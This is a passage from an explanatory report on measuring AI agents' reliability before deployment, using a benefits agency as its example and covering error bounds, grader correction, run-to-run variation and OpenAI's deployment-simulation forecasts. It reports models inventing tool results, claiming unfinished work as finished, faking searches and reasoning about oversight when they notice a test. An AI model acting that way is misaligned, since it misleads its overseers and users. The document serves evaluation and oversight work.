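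The unit matters just as much. Because failures add up over an agent's steps, its error rate per draft is higher than its rate per step, and the rate per claimant can be higher still. If the agency makes a new decision on each allowance every month and gets 2 percent of decisions wrong, independently of one another, about 21 percent of claimants receive at least one wrong decision over a year. Both figures describe the same quality of work. Pan and colleagues add that reports from the field often lack a denominator. Forty complaints in March, for example, can't be converted to a rate without the number of decisions made that month.

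The agency then needs a standard of correctness. A draft might count as correct if it reaches the right decision, or only if every statement in the letter is also true. The agency also needs a rule for drafts that the agent declines to finish. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when an agent notices that its information is incomplete and escalates the case to a person. That seems right, but an agent that escalated every claim would then have an error rate of zero, so the agency should publish the share of escalated claims next to the error rate.

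The agency should also decide how severe each type of error is before it sees any results, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss an awkward error as minor. Three classes of severity might be enough: errors that don't affect the claimant, wrong amounts that the agency can correct later, and claims wrongly refused or payments wrongly stopped.

Finally, the agency needs the error rate of the officers who do the work now. Suppose officers get 40 of 500 claims wrong and the agent gets 50 of another 500 wrong. The agent's error rate is 2 percentage points higher in this sample, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 points lower to 5.5 points higher. Giving both the same claims would usually narrow the interval, since neither could then get an easier set. The graders should not know which drafts came from the agent.

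### What a clean test can rule out

With 50 errors in 500 claims, the margin of sampling error is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so the agency can expect between 7,400 and 12,600 wrong drafts a year. That range is wide for deciding how many officers to hire, but still usable.

Rare errors are harder to measure. Suppose the agency draws 300 claims at random and the agent makes no serious error in any of them. If the true rate of serious errors is p, a single claim goes right with probability 1 − p, and 300 in a row go right with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, the agency looks for the value at which a clean test would have only a 5 percent chance:

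(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean claims, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 percent, which over a year could mean as many as 1,000 claimants with a serious error. The true rate could be anywhere below 1 percent, and may well be zero. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, the agency would need about 3,000 clean claims.

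*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, a test of 520 prompts has a 59 percent chance of finding none.

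Finding an error increases the required sample size. One serious error in 300 claims raises the upper bound from 1 to about 1.6 percent. To show a rate below 0.1 percent despite one error, the agency would need about 4,700 claims. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers programs that control simulated robots, suggests testing in stages and continuing only while the target can still be met. This saves money, but a tester who checks the results after every batch and stops when they look good will certify too many bad agents. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) therefore uses bounds that hold no matter when the tester stops.

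Testers can also estimate how likely the agent is to fail in a way nobody has yet seen. A classic method divides the number of kinds of failure that occurred exactly once by the number of claims tested. If 500 test claims reveal twelve kinds of failure, and five of those occurred once each, then roughly 5/500, or 1 percent, of future claims will bring a new kind of failure. An agency that keeps finding new kinds of failure has probably not tested enough, even if the agent's total error rate is low.

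All these bounds assume that the tester would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking of any study with no recorded harm how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for harm. If the agency's grader reads only the draft letters, 3,000 clean claims provide no evidence about stopped payments.

### Success once and success every time

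An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on another. Researchers measure this variation with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k separate attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal the average success rate.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^8, the probability of getting a claim right on all eight attempts. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on every claim has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. An agent that always succeeds on nine claims in ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90 percent, because repeating a claim doesn't change the result.

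| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent chance on every claim | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Nine claims in ten always right, one always wrong | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agency that runs each claim once gets 10,000 wrong drafts a year from either agent. But the erratic agent will treat two people with identical circumstances differently, which is hard for a public office to defend. Its errors are also easier to find, since running a claim three times and comparing the drafts would expose many of them. The steady agent repeats the same mistake each time it runs a claim, so comparing drafts wouldn't expose it. But if its failures all involve, say, claimants with two employers, the agency can send those claims to officers and leave the rest to the agent.

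To estimate pass^k, the agency should run each claim more than k times. If a claim succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, and this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average. The agency has to calculate the estimate for each claim and then average the results. Raising the overall success rate of 90 percent to the eighth power would give 43 percent for the steady agent too, which is wrong.

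In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary from run to run. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds and two settings for output randomness, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many announcements of progress are based on a gain of 2 or 3 points from a single run.

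Setting randomness to zero did not remove the variation. Large computing systems round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, and a tiny difference can change which word the agent writes next. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 words or word fragments, after which the agent planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source in the other. It put its fix in the wrong place and failed in the first run, but looked more widely and succeeded in the second.

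Agents solved many more problems at least once in five attempts than they solved in all five. DeepSWE-preview, a model tuned for programming, solved 34.4 percent of problems on an average attempt in one scaffold, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5 percent in all five. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the corresponding figures were 63.5, 76.2 and 49.1 percent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

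### More runs or more claims

Those calculations help a developer find out which of two agents is better on the same 500 problems. An agency instead wants to know how an agent will do on new claims, which it can only partly learn by running the agent on the old ones again.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose a test has M independently chosen tasks and N runs of each. Write τ² for the variance in the success probability from one task to another, and q for the average variance between runs of the same task. Then

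variance of the average score = τ²/M + q/(M × N)

Adding tasks reduces the error from both differences between tasks and differences between runs of the same task, while adding runs reduces only the error from differences between runs. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error, a measure of how far the average is likely to be off, was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of the correct figure.

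An agency with a fixed budget should run its agent a few times on each claim, then spend the rest of the money on new claims. Suppose the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on average, and two thirds of the variance lies between claims. With 500 claims run once each, the standard error is 1.34 percentage points. Running each claim five times lowers it to 1.15, and running each a hundred times lowers it only to 1.10. A few runs of each claim are worthwhile because another run costs far less than writing a new claim, and repeated runs also show whether the agent is erratic.

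The same mistake can make the rule of three give too low an upper bound. If the agency runs 30 claims ten times each and sees no serious error, it has 300 clean runs. But if the agent makes the same mistakes every time, those runs count as only 30 cases, and the upper bound is about 10 percent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers have reported results that can be misread this way, including a near-zero result from OpenAI that came from repeated attempts at a single task. The paper also notes that a reported failure rate of 0 percent is hard to interpret without the number of cases and the rounding, since 0.4 percent also rounds to zero.

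### When the grader is wrong

Every kind of grader makes some mistakes, which we have ignored so far. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of wrong drafts it flags, and specificity is the share of correct drafts it passes.

The grader flags wrong drafts it has recognised and correct drafts it has misjudged. If the true error rate is θ, then

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

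Solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 6 percent of drafts, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. The true error rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.03/0.77, or about 3.9 percent. Out of 1,000 drafts, about 39 are wrong, and the grader flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 961 correct ones. Almost half of the drafts it flags are therefore correct, because correct drafts far outnumber wrong ones.

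Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models as graders and shows that a weak grader makes good agents look worse than they are and bad agents look better. With the grader in the example, the raw error rate is too high when fewer than 13 percent of drafts are wrong and too low when more are.

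The correction requires a calibration set, meaning drafts that both the grader and a trusted person have judged. The corrected rate can be very sensitive to the grader accuracy estimated from that set. If the specificity in the example were 95 percent instead of 97, the corrected rate would be 1.3 percent, and at 98 percent it would be 5.1 percent. Suppose the agency has 1,000 graded drafts and estimates the grader's accuracy from 200 correct drafts and 100 wrong ones. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.4 to 7.4 percent for the true error rate.

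That is worse than using no automatic grader. If officers graded 300 randomly chosen drafts themselves, the interval would be about 1.7 to 6.1 percent. They would also read far fewer drafts, because at an error rate of 3.9 percent they would need to read about 2,600 to find 100 wrong ones for the calibration set. The corrected score is better only under some combinations of error rate and grader accuracy, which Lee and colleagues map out. For an agent with few errors, a modest sample that officers grade by hand may well be the better choice, provided the officers are reliable.

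The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. This value is zero if the grader flags right and wrong drafts equally often, and the formula then divides by zero. When the value is just above zero, the division magnifies small errors in the other numbers, and the variance of the result grows with the inverse square of the value. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the grader must at least do better than random guessing.

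When comparing two agents, measuring the grader's accuracy once and using the result for both saves work, but the grader may judge one agent's output more accurately than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions. In biology, one grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another. In one case, using the same accuracy estimate for both models made the better one appear clearly worse. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately for each model. An agency comparing two suppliers should do the same, since a fluent letter may fool a grader more easily than a clumsy one.

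### Whether reliability has risen with accuracy

An error rate leaves out much of what makes an agent dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four further properties from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. All its scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Property | Main formula | What it would mean for benefit claims |
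|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Average over tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)², combined with the similarity of actions and of costs between runs | The same claim gets the same result each time |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 | The agent copes when the register times out or a claimant words her request differently |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (stated confidence − outcome)², where success counts as 1 and failure as 0 | The agent is less sure of the drafts that are wrong |
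| Safety | 1 − probability of breaking a rule × average severity when it does | Violations are few and mild |

A task that the agent completes in half of its runs scores 0 on the first part of consistency, and a task that it always completes or always fails scores 1. The erratic agent with a 90 percent chance of getting each claim right would score 0.64, and the steady one would score 1. An agent that fails reliably therefore scores well, which is deliberate, because the measure is meant to separate reliability from ability. Similarly, an agent that gets 40 percent of claims right under all conditions scores a perfect 1 on robustness.

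Predictability has two components, calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have one without the other. An agent is well calibrated if it is right 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if it tends to report more confidence in a correct draft than in a wrong one. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence in every claim, and is right 90 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. Its confidence would be useless for deciding which claims to send to an officer.

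Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over two years. They ran each model five times on every task in GAIA, a set of 165 research and office tasks, and on the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that an earlier audit had found sound. Accuracy rose a good deal over the two years, but overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

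Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency remained low. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse. Most models handled failing tools well, but some still did worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

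The overall score supports only limited conclusions. It gives equal weight to three properties that an agency might value very differently, and the study used one scaffold for each benchmark. Twenty-six airline tasks is also a small sample, for the reasons Milletarì and Kundu give. The study also found that a newer model with a higher success rate may be no better at giving the same answer twice. This narrower finding seems fairly solid, because it doesn't depend on the weights.

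### Severity and the people behind the average

To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues give a violation a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high. They leave safety out of the overall score because they think an average would hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself a weighted average, so it can hide them too. Suppose one agent makes only minor errors, in 5 percent of claims, while another makes minor errors in 4 percent and wrongly stops payments in 1 percent. Their safety scores are nearly the same, at 0.988 and 0.980, although the second agent stops 1,000 people's payments a year.

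The weights also imply that four minor errors are as bad as one severe error, and an agency would struggle to justify that or any other ratio between wrong reason codes and unpaid rent. Publishing a separate rate for each class, with its own upper bound and limit, is simpler. The agency might accept minor errors in 5 percent of claims but refuse to deploy the agent until the upper bound on wrongly stopped payments is below 0.1 percent, which again requires 3,000 cases without such an error.

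Errors can also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 90,000 of the agency's claimants have a single employer, and the agent gets 2 percent of their claims wrong. The other 10,000 have several employers, and the agent gets 32 percent of theirs wrong. That makes 1,800 plus 3,200 errors, or 5 percent overall. The agency could truthfully say that its agent is right 95 percent of the time, while nearly a third of the people with several employers receive a wrong draft.

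Benchmarks show the same pattern. In *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 146 problems in biological data analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38 percent overall. It solved 22 percent of the quality-control problems and 62 percent of those that required making measurements comparable. But the second category had so few problems that the interval for its 62 percent ran from 17 to 100 percent. Splitting an ordinary test into groups after the fact often produces large differences that may not be real.

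A random sample of 500 claims will contain about five from a group that makes up 1 percent of claimants. If all five drafts are correct, the true error rate for that group could still be as high as 45 percent. The agency can avoid this by drawing a fixed number of claims, perhaps 300, from each group that matters and weighting the results by group size to get the overall rate. The rule of three applies to each group separately, so finding no errors in 300 claims from one group doesn't limit how high the error rate could be in the others.

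The agency should choose the groups beforehand, because with twenty groups at least one is likely to look unusually bad by chance. Obvious candidates include age, language and disability, as well as circumstances that make a file difficult, such as several jobs, a recent move or a common surname. These circumstances may well overlap with the other groups. For example, if surnames repeat more often in one immigrant community, errors from mixing up people with the same name will fall mainly on that community, even if the agent never uses anyone's origin.

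Averages can also hide the damage that an update does. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on the tasks of ThinkingBox-Bench. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 48 to 62 percent, but of the 104 tasks, the observed success rate rose on 69 and fell on 28. Some of those changes were probably chance, since each task had a limited number of runs. An agency should keep the old version's result for each claim and compare it with the new version's, starting with the claims that the old version got right.

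## Comparisons of test results with behaviour in use

The agency can't determine from statistics alone whether its live claims and case system will resemble those in the test. To learn how much the differences matter, somebody has to test a system, put it to use and compare the results. OpenAI has done this for its chat models. Other researchers have studied a narrower question, whether automatic scores agree with the judgement of working programmers.

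### Why a test result may not carry over

Results on deliberately hard tasks can move in the opposite direction from results on ordinary ones. OpenAI tests new models on "challenging prompts", user messages that made earlier models misbehave. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of these prompts on which the model assisted with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent. In ordinary use, the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI's Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. An agency that builds its test from claims its old software got wrong could similarly misjudge whether new software will do better on ordinary claims.

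The test environment usually has fewer faults and gaps than the live one. In the agency's copy of the case system, the wage register responds immediately and every claimant has a complete file. The live register may time out on a busy morning, and the agent may then decide a claim on incomplete evidence.

Real claimants also differ from the language models that play them in tests. Tabassi and colleagues consider current simulations poor proxies, partly because even experts understand little about how people learn and adapt. Claimants may adapt to the agent. If an advice group notices that the agent asks fewer questions when a form includes "hours reduced by employer", the phrase will soon appear on many forms, and no test written before the launch will contain it.

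Most tests are short, while an agent in use may work for days and carry information from one task to the next. An agent that keeps notes could misread a rule in March and still apply that misreading in June. A test that resets the agent after every claim would not reveal this. Long conversations also cause problems. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative, and each question looks harmless by itself. Salesforce reports that performance on its own benchmark of business tasks, CRMArena-Pro, fell to about 35 percent when agents had to ask follow-up questions. Salesforce sells a platform for agents and uses the result to argue that generic agents are not good enough, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

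Suppliers often change the model or its scaffold after the test. Even small changes may matter. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more over the weeks that one model was in use than from that model to the next. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so they can't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of shifts in what users asked. In either case, a test result may no longer describe the agent a few months later.

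Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. An agent that processes benefit claims might take more care over a claimant whose details look made up than over a real one, and the agency would then underestimate the agent's error rate.

### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce several of these problems at once by testing on real conversations. In a method they call deployment simulation, they took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another OpenAI model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some concern forbidden content, such as hate, and others concern honesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The share of replies showing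 each kind of misbehaviour served as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model was released, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic and compared the two rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases, between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files. These are some of its results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

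| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work as finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

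Developers most want to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Challenging prompts exist for nine of the categories, so the two methods can be compared in 27 cases across three releases. In 13 of those cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and challenging prompts did so in 7.

That is a clear advantage, but it rests on the five cases in which only one method was right. Three of the five concern extremism, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts, so the older method gave no direction. Nine of the 13 cases are also retrospective, since only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes. Even those were not made entirely in advance, because the team registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered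 new ones in April, one day before it looked at the outcomes.

Deployment simulation was less successful at forecasting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the team compared it with a method that needs no simulation, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but did slightly worse on average on the scoring rule that the team had chosen beforehand. It was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A forecaster can't use this to choose between the methods, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

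Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets this broad pattern right will score well. On the figures published for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

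The largest error was for the fake search in the last row of the table. The simulation predicted 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own conversations, which removed any difference between old and new users. Most of the large errors remained, so the main problem was that the simulated environment did not match the real product. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the mismatch they think was mainly responsible, but they have not yet published forecasts that test the fix.

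The simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. The fake searches first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an automatic audit of simulated replies would have exposed them before that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. A simulation of 1 million conversations will probably not include a disaster that occurs once in 10 million.

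In this study, OpenAI tested its own models with its own graders, on conversations that outsiders cannot see. Outsiders can use public conversations instead, but the forecasts are somewhat less accurate. When Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

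A benefits agency is better placed than most outsiders to forecast an agent's errors, because it has records of past claims, as OpenAI has records of past conversations. It can run a new agent on last month's claims, forecast its errors from the results, and compare the forecast with the errors that officers find after launch. But OpenAI checked only forecasts about single chat replies, and an agent that decides claims also has to use tools.

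### Recognising a test and replaying work with tools

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in a safety test and for reasoning about how it was being overseen.

| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Conventional tests |
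|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identifies a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9 to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a safety test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2 to 26.8% in safety tests, none in ability tests |
| Reasoning considers the oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8 to 76% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real use mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

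A model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested while it works. The copy recognised every SWE-bench run as a test, yet GPT-5.2 never mentioned a safety test in its reasoning on those tasks. On safety tests, the model often did reason about oversight, and an automatic monitor judged that this reasoning affected its decisions, which is more worrying. These measurements would miss a model that noticed a test but left it out of its written reasoning. Using real conversations should help even then, because it removes the signs of a test.

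The openings of real conversations are harder to use in tests when the work depends on tools. A chat reply depends only on the earlier conversation, but an agent's next step may depend on what a database contains, and testing on the live database is too dangerous.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 continue them. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model, acting as judge, then compared a real and a simulated continuation and guessed which was real. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the judge mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6 percent of the time. When it had all of them, the judge did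 so 49.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing at random.

The simulated tools were realistic enough to fool the judge, but GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged them, so it may have missed flaws in its own simulations. The researchers also published forecasts of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in coding work, but they do not compare these with what happened. It is still unknown whether convincing simulated tools lead to accurate forecasts.

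Replaying a benefit claim requires the wage register as it stood on the day of the claim, just as replaying a coding task requires the old code. If the register overwrites old entries, the agency can't replay last year's claims faithfully. To replay future claims, it would have to save the agent's queries and the register's responses at the time of each claim.

### Whether rankings hold on new tasks

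*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking agents by predictive validity, the correlation between an agent's rank on a benchmark's tasks and its rank on tasks outside the benchmark. The main evidence comes from a contest in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The teams could see their scores on public tasks, and the organisers then ranked a smaller number of the teams on hidden tasks.

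In the planning part of the contest, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams, and average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. In the execution part, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. With so few teams, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the result doesn't establish that the public ranking was useless, and Patel and colleagues call it suggestive only. The planning result is firmer, although the 20 teams had only eight different public scores between them, so many of the public ranks were ties.

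These correlations are far below the 0.90 to 0.96 in Ndzomga's study, which compared each benchmark only with part of itself. The contest tested agents on new tasks after teams had been able to tune them to the public ones. An agency that chooses a supplier from a public leaderboard is in a situation closer to the contest than to Ndzomga's study.

Patel and colleagues suggest three tests of increasing difficulty. Testers can hold back a random part of the benchmark, rank the agents on some types of equipment and check the ranking on another, or reword the tasks without changing their meaning. The benefits agency could rank two agents on housing claims and see whether the order holds for disability claims. The team also proposes a combined score:

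score = α × average result − β × instability of rank − γ × spread of results across tasks

They have not yet fitted the weights α, β and γ, and they ran no new experiments. But they state in advance which results would refute their claims, including a correlation of 0.85 or more between the original and new rankings on at least two of the three tests.

However, hidden tasks are still test tasks, so a ranking that holds on them is weaker evidence than a comparison with real work. An agency also cannot replace that comparison by looking at which agents other organisations use. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.05 between 50 agents' benchmark results and their popularity, although many of the agents had no published score or no public usage figures.

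### Work that passes the tests but not the reviewer

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, recruited four maintainers of three software projects that supply problems to SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are the people who would have to accept an agent's work, and these four reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

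To measure how strict the reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose work was accepted as often as people's would score 100 percent. Even after this adjustment, the reviewers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

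Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem, even though the tests had passed. A benefits agency could see the same range of faults in drafts that reach the right decision. Some might be letters that officers would not want to sign, and others might answer the wrong question.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The results suggest that the gap between test scores and acceptance was widening by about 10 points a year, but this trend was much weaker when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

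Experienced reviewers accepted 68 percent of the work that their own projects had already accepted, so an office that uses old decisions as its standard should not assume the agent is wrong when it disagrees with one. The agency should have officers review some old human decisions alongside the agent's drafts, without telling them which is which.

Even when an AI agent's work is acceptable, it may not save time. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR asked experienced programmers to list the tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent; METR, 2026). Leading models could by then solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help, so a forecast of time savings based on those scores would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

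METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI than without it (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The new recruits took 4 percent less (confidence interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger.

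Programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of it because they did not want to do them by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem worse. Some programmers also worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

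A benefits agency may face the same difficulty a year after it introduces an agent, when officers are used to having drafts. It should therefore measure the office's speed and error rate before the launch.

### The source of the "37 percent gap"

Companies that sell services around AI agents often publish figures for the gap between test results and performance in use. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* reports a 37 percent gap between laboratory benchmarks and real-world deployment, and says the research drew on production data from Amazon Web Services. Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability* gives the same figure but attributes it to an analysis by another company, Kili Technology. Both posts also say that costs vary by a factor of 50 for similar accuracy.

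Both numbers appear in *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), which Firstsource names as its source. Mehta tested six agents on 300 tasks modelled on office work but did not measure how any of them performed in production. For the 37 percent figure, the paper cites a 2024 AWS report but misnames its authors.

That report is *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), and its 37 percent is the difference, in percentage points, between two designs. A team of agents completed 90 percent of 30 software tasks (27 tasks), while a single agent with all the same tools completed 53 percent (16 tasks). Language models simulated both the users and the tools, so neither figure comes from production. A misreading is the most likely explanation, because Mehta quotes the 90 and the 53 percent in the same sentence as the supposed gap.

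Mehta's paper similarly claims to predict "production success" without checking how the agents performed in use. It compares test scores with the opinions of 15 specialists on whether the agents were ready to deploy, and reports a correlation of 0.83 for its own combined score and 0.41 for accuracy alone.

The true gap may be larger or smaller than 37 percent. No single figure could be right for all agents, because the gap depends on the test, the agent and the work. An agency that sees this figure in a sales presentation should ignore it and measure its own gap.

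### Trials on live cases

Tabassi and colleagues call for controlled pilots, monitored trials with real users and continued monitoring after launch. The most cautious version is shadow operation, in which an agent works on live cases but its output has no effect. In the benefits example, the agent drafts a decision on each new claim, officers decide the claim as usual without seeing the draft, and the agency later compares the two.

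Nevada's trial on old appeals came close to this. Its officials could find the tool's errors without affecting any claimant, but old cases may not reflect the latest rules or include new kinds of claim. OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding sessions is similar but more elaborate, and uses simulated tools to keep the new model away from live systems.

A shadow trial needs a fair way to settle disagreements between the agent and the officer. Suppose the agency runs 8,000 claims through a shadow trial in a month, and the two reach different decisions on 1,000. Experienced colleagues examine these claims without knowing which decision was the agent's. They find only the agent wrong in 600, only the officer wrong in 350 and both wrong in 50. The agent has made at least 650 errors.

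The agent and the officers have probably both made more errors than a check of their disagreements would find, because they can make the same mistake. If colleagues check 300 of the 7,000 claims on which the two agreed and find six wrong, about 140 of the 7,000 are likely to be wrong. Adding these to the errors found among the disagreements brings the agent's estimated total to 790, or 9.9 percent of all claims, and the officers' to 540, or 6.8 percent.

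In a shadow trial, the agent must be able to read live records but not change them. Testers need to check this separation, because some test environments in 2026 turned out to be connected to live systems by mistake. The separation also limits what the trial can reveal. Because the agent can't send letters or save drafts in the case system, the trial won't show whether claimants misunderstand the letters or whether saving a draft closes the file.

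Staged release exposes these effects while limiting the damage. The agency lets the agent draft real decisions for a small share of claims, checks the drafts closely, and increases the share only if the results meet limits it set beforehand. It should choose the claims at random. If managers give the agent the simple ones, the results will be a poor guide to the next stage. Random choice also leaves a comparable group of claims that officers handle without the agent. METR found such a group hard to preserve once people had grown used to AI.

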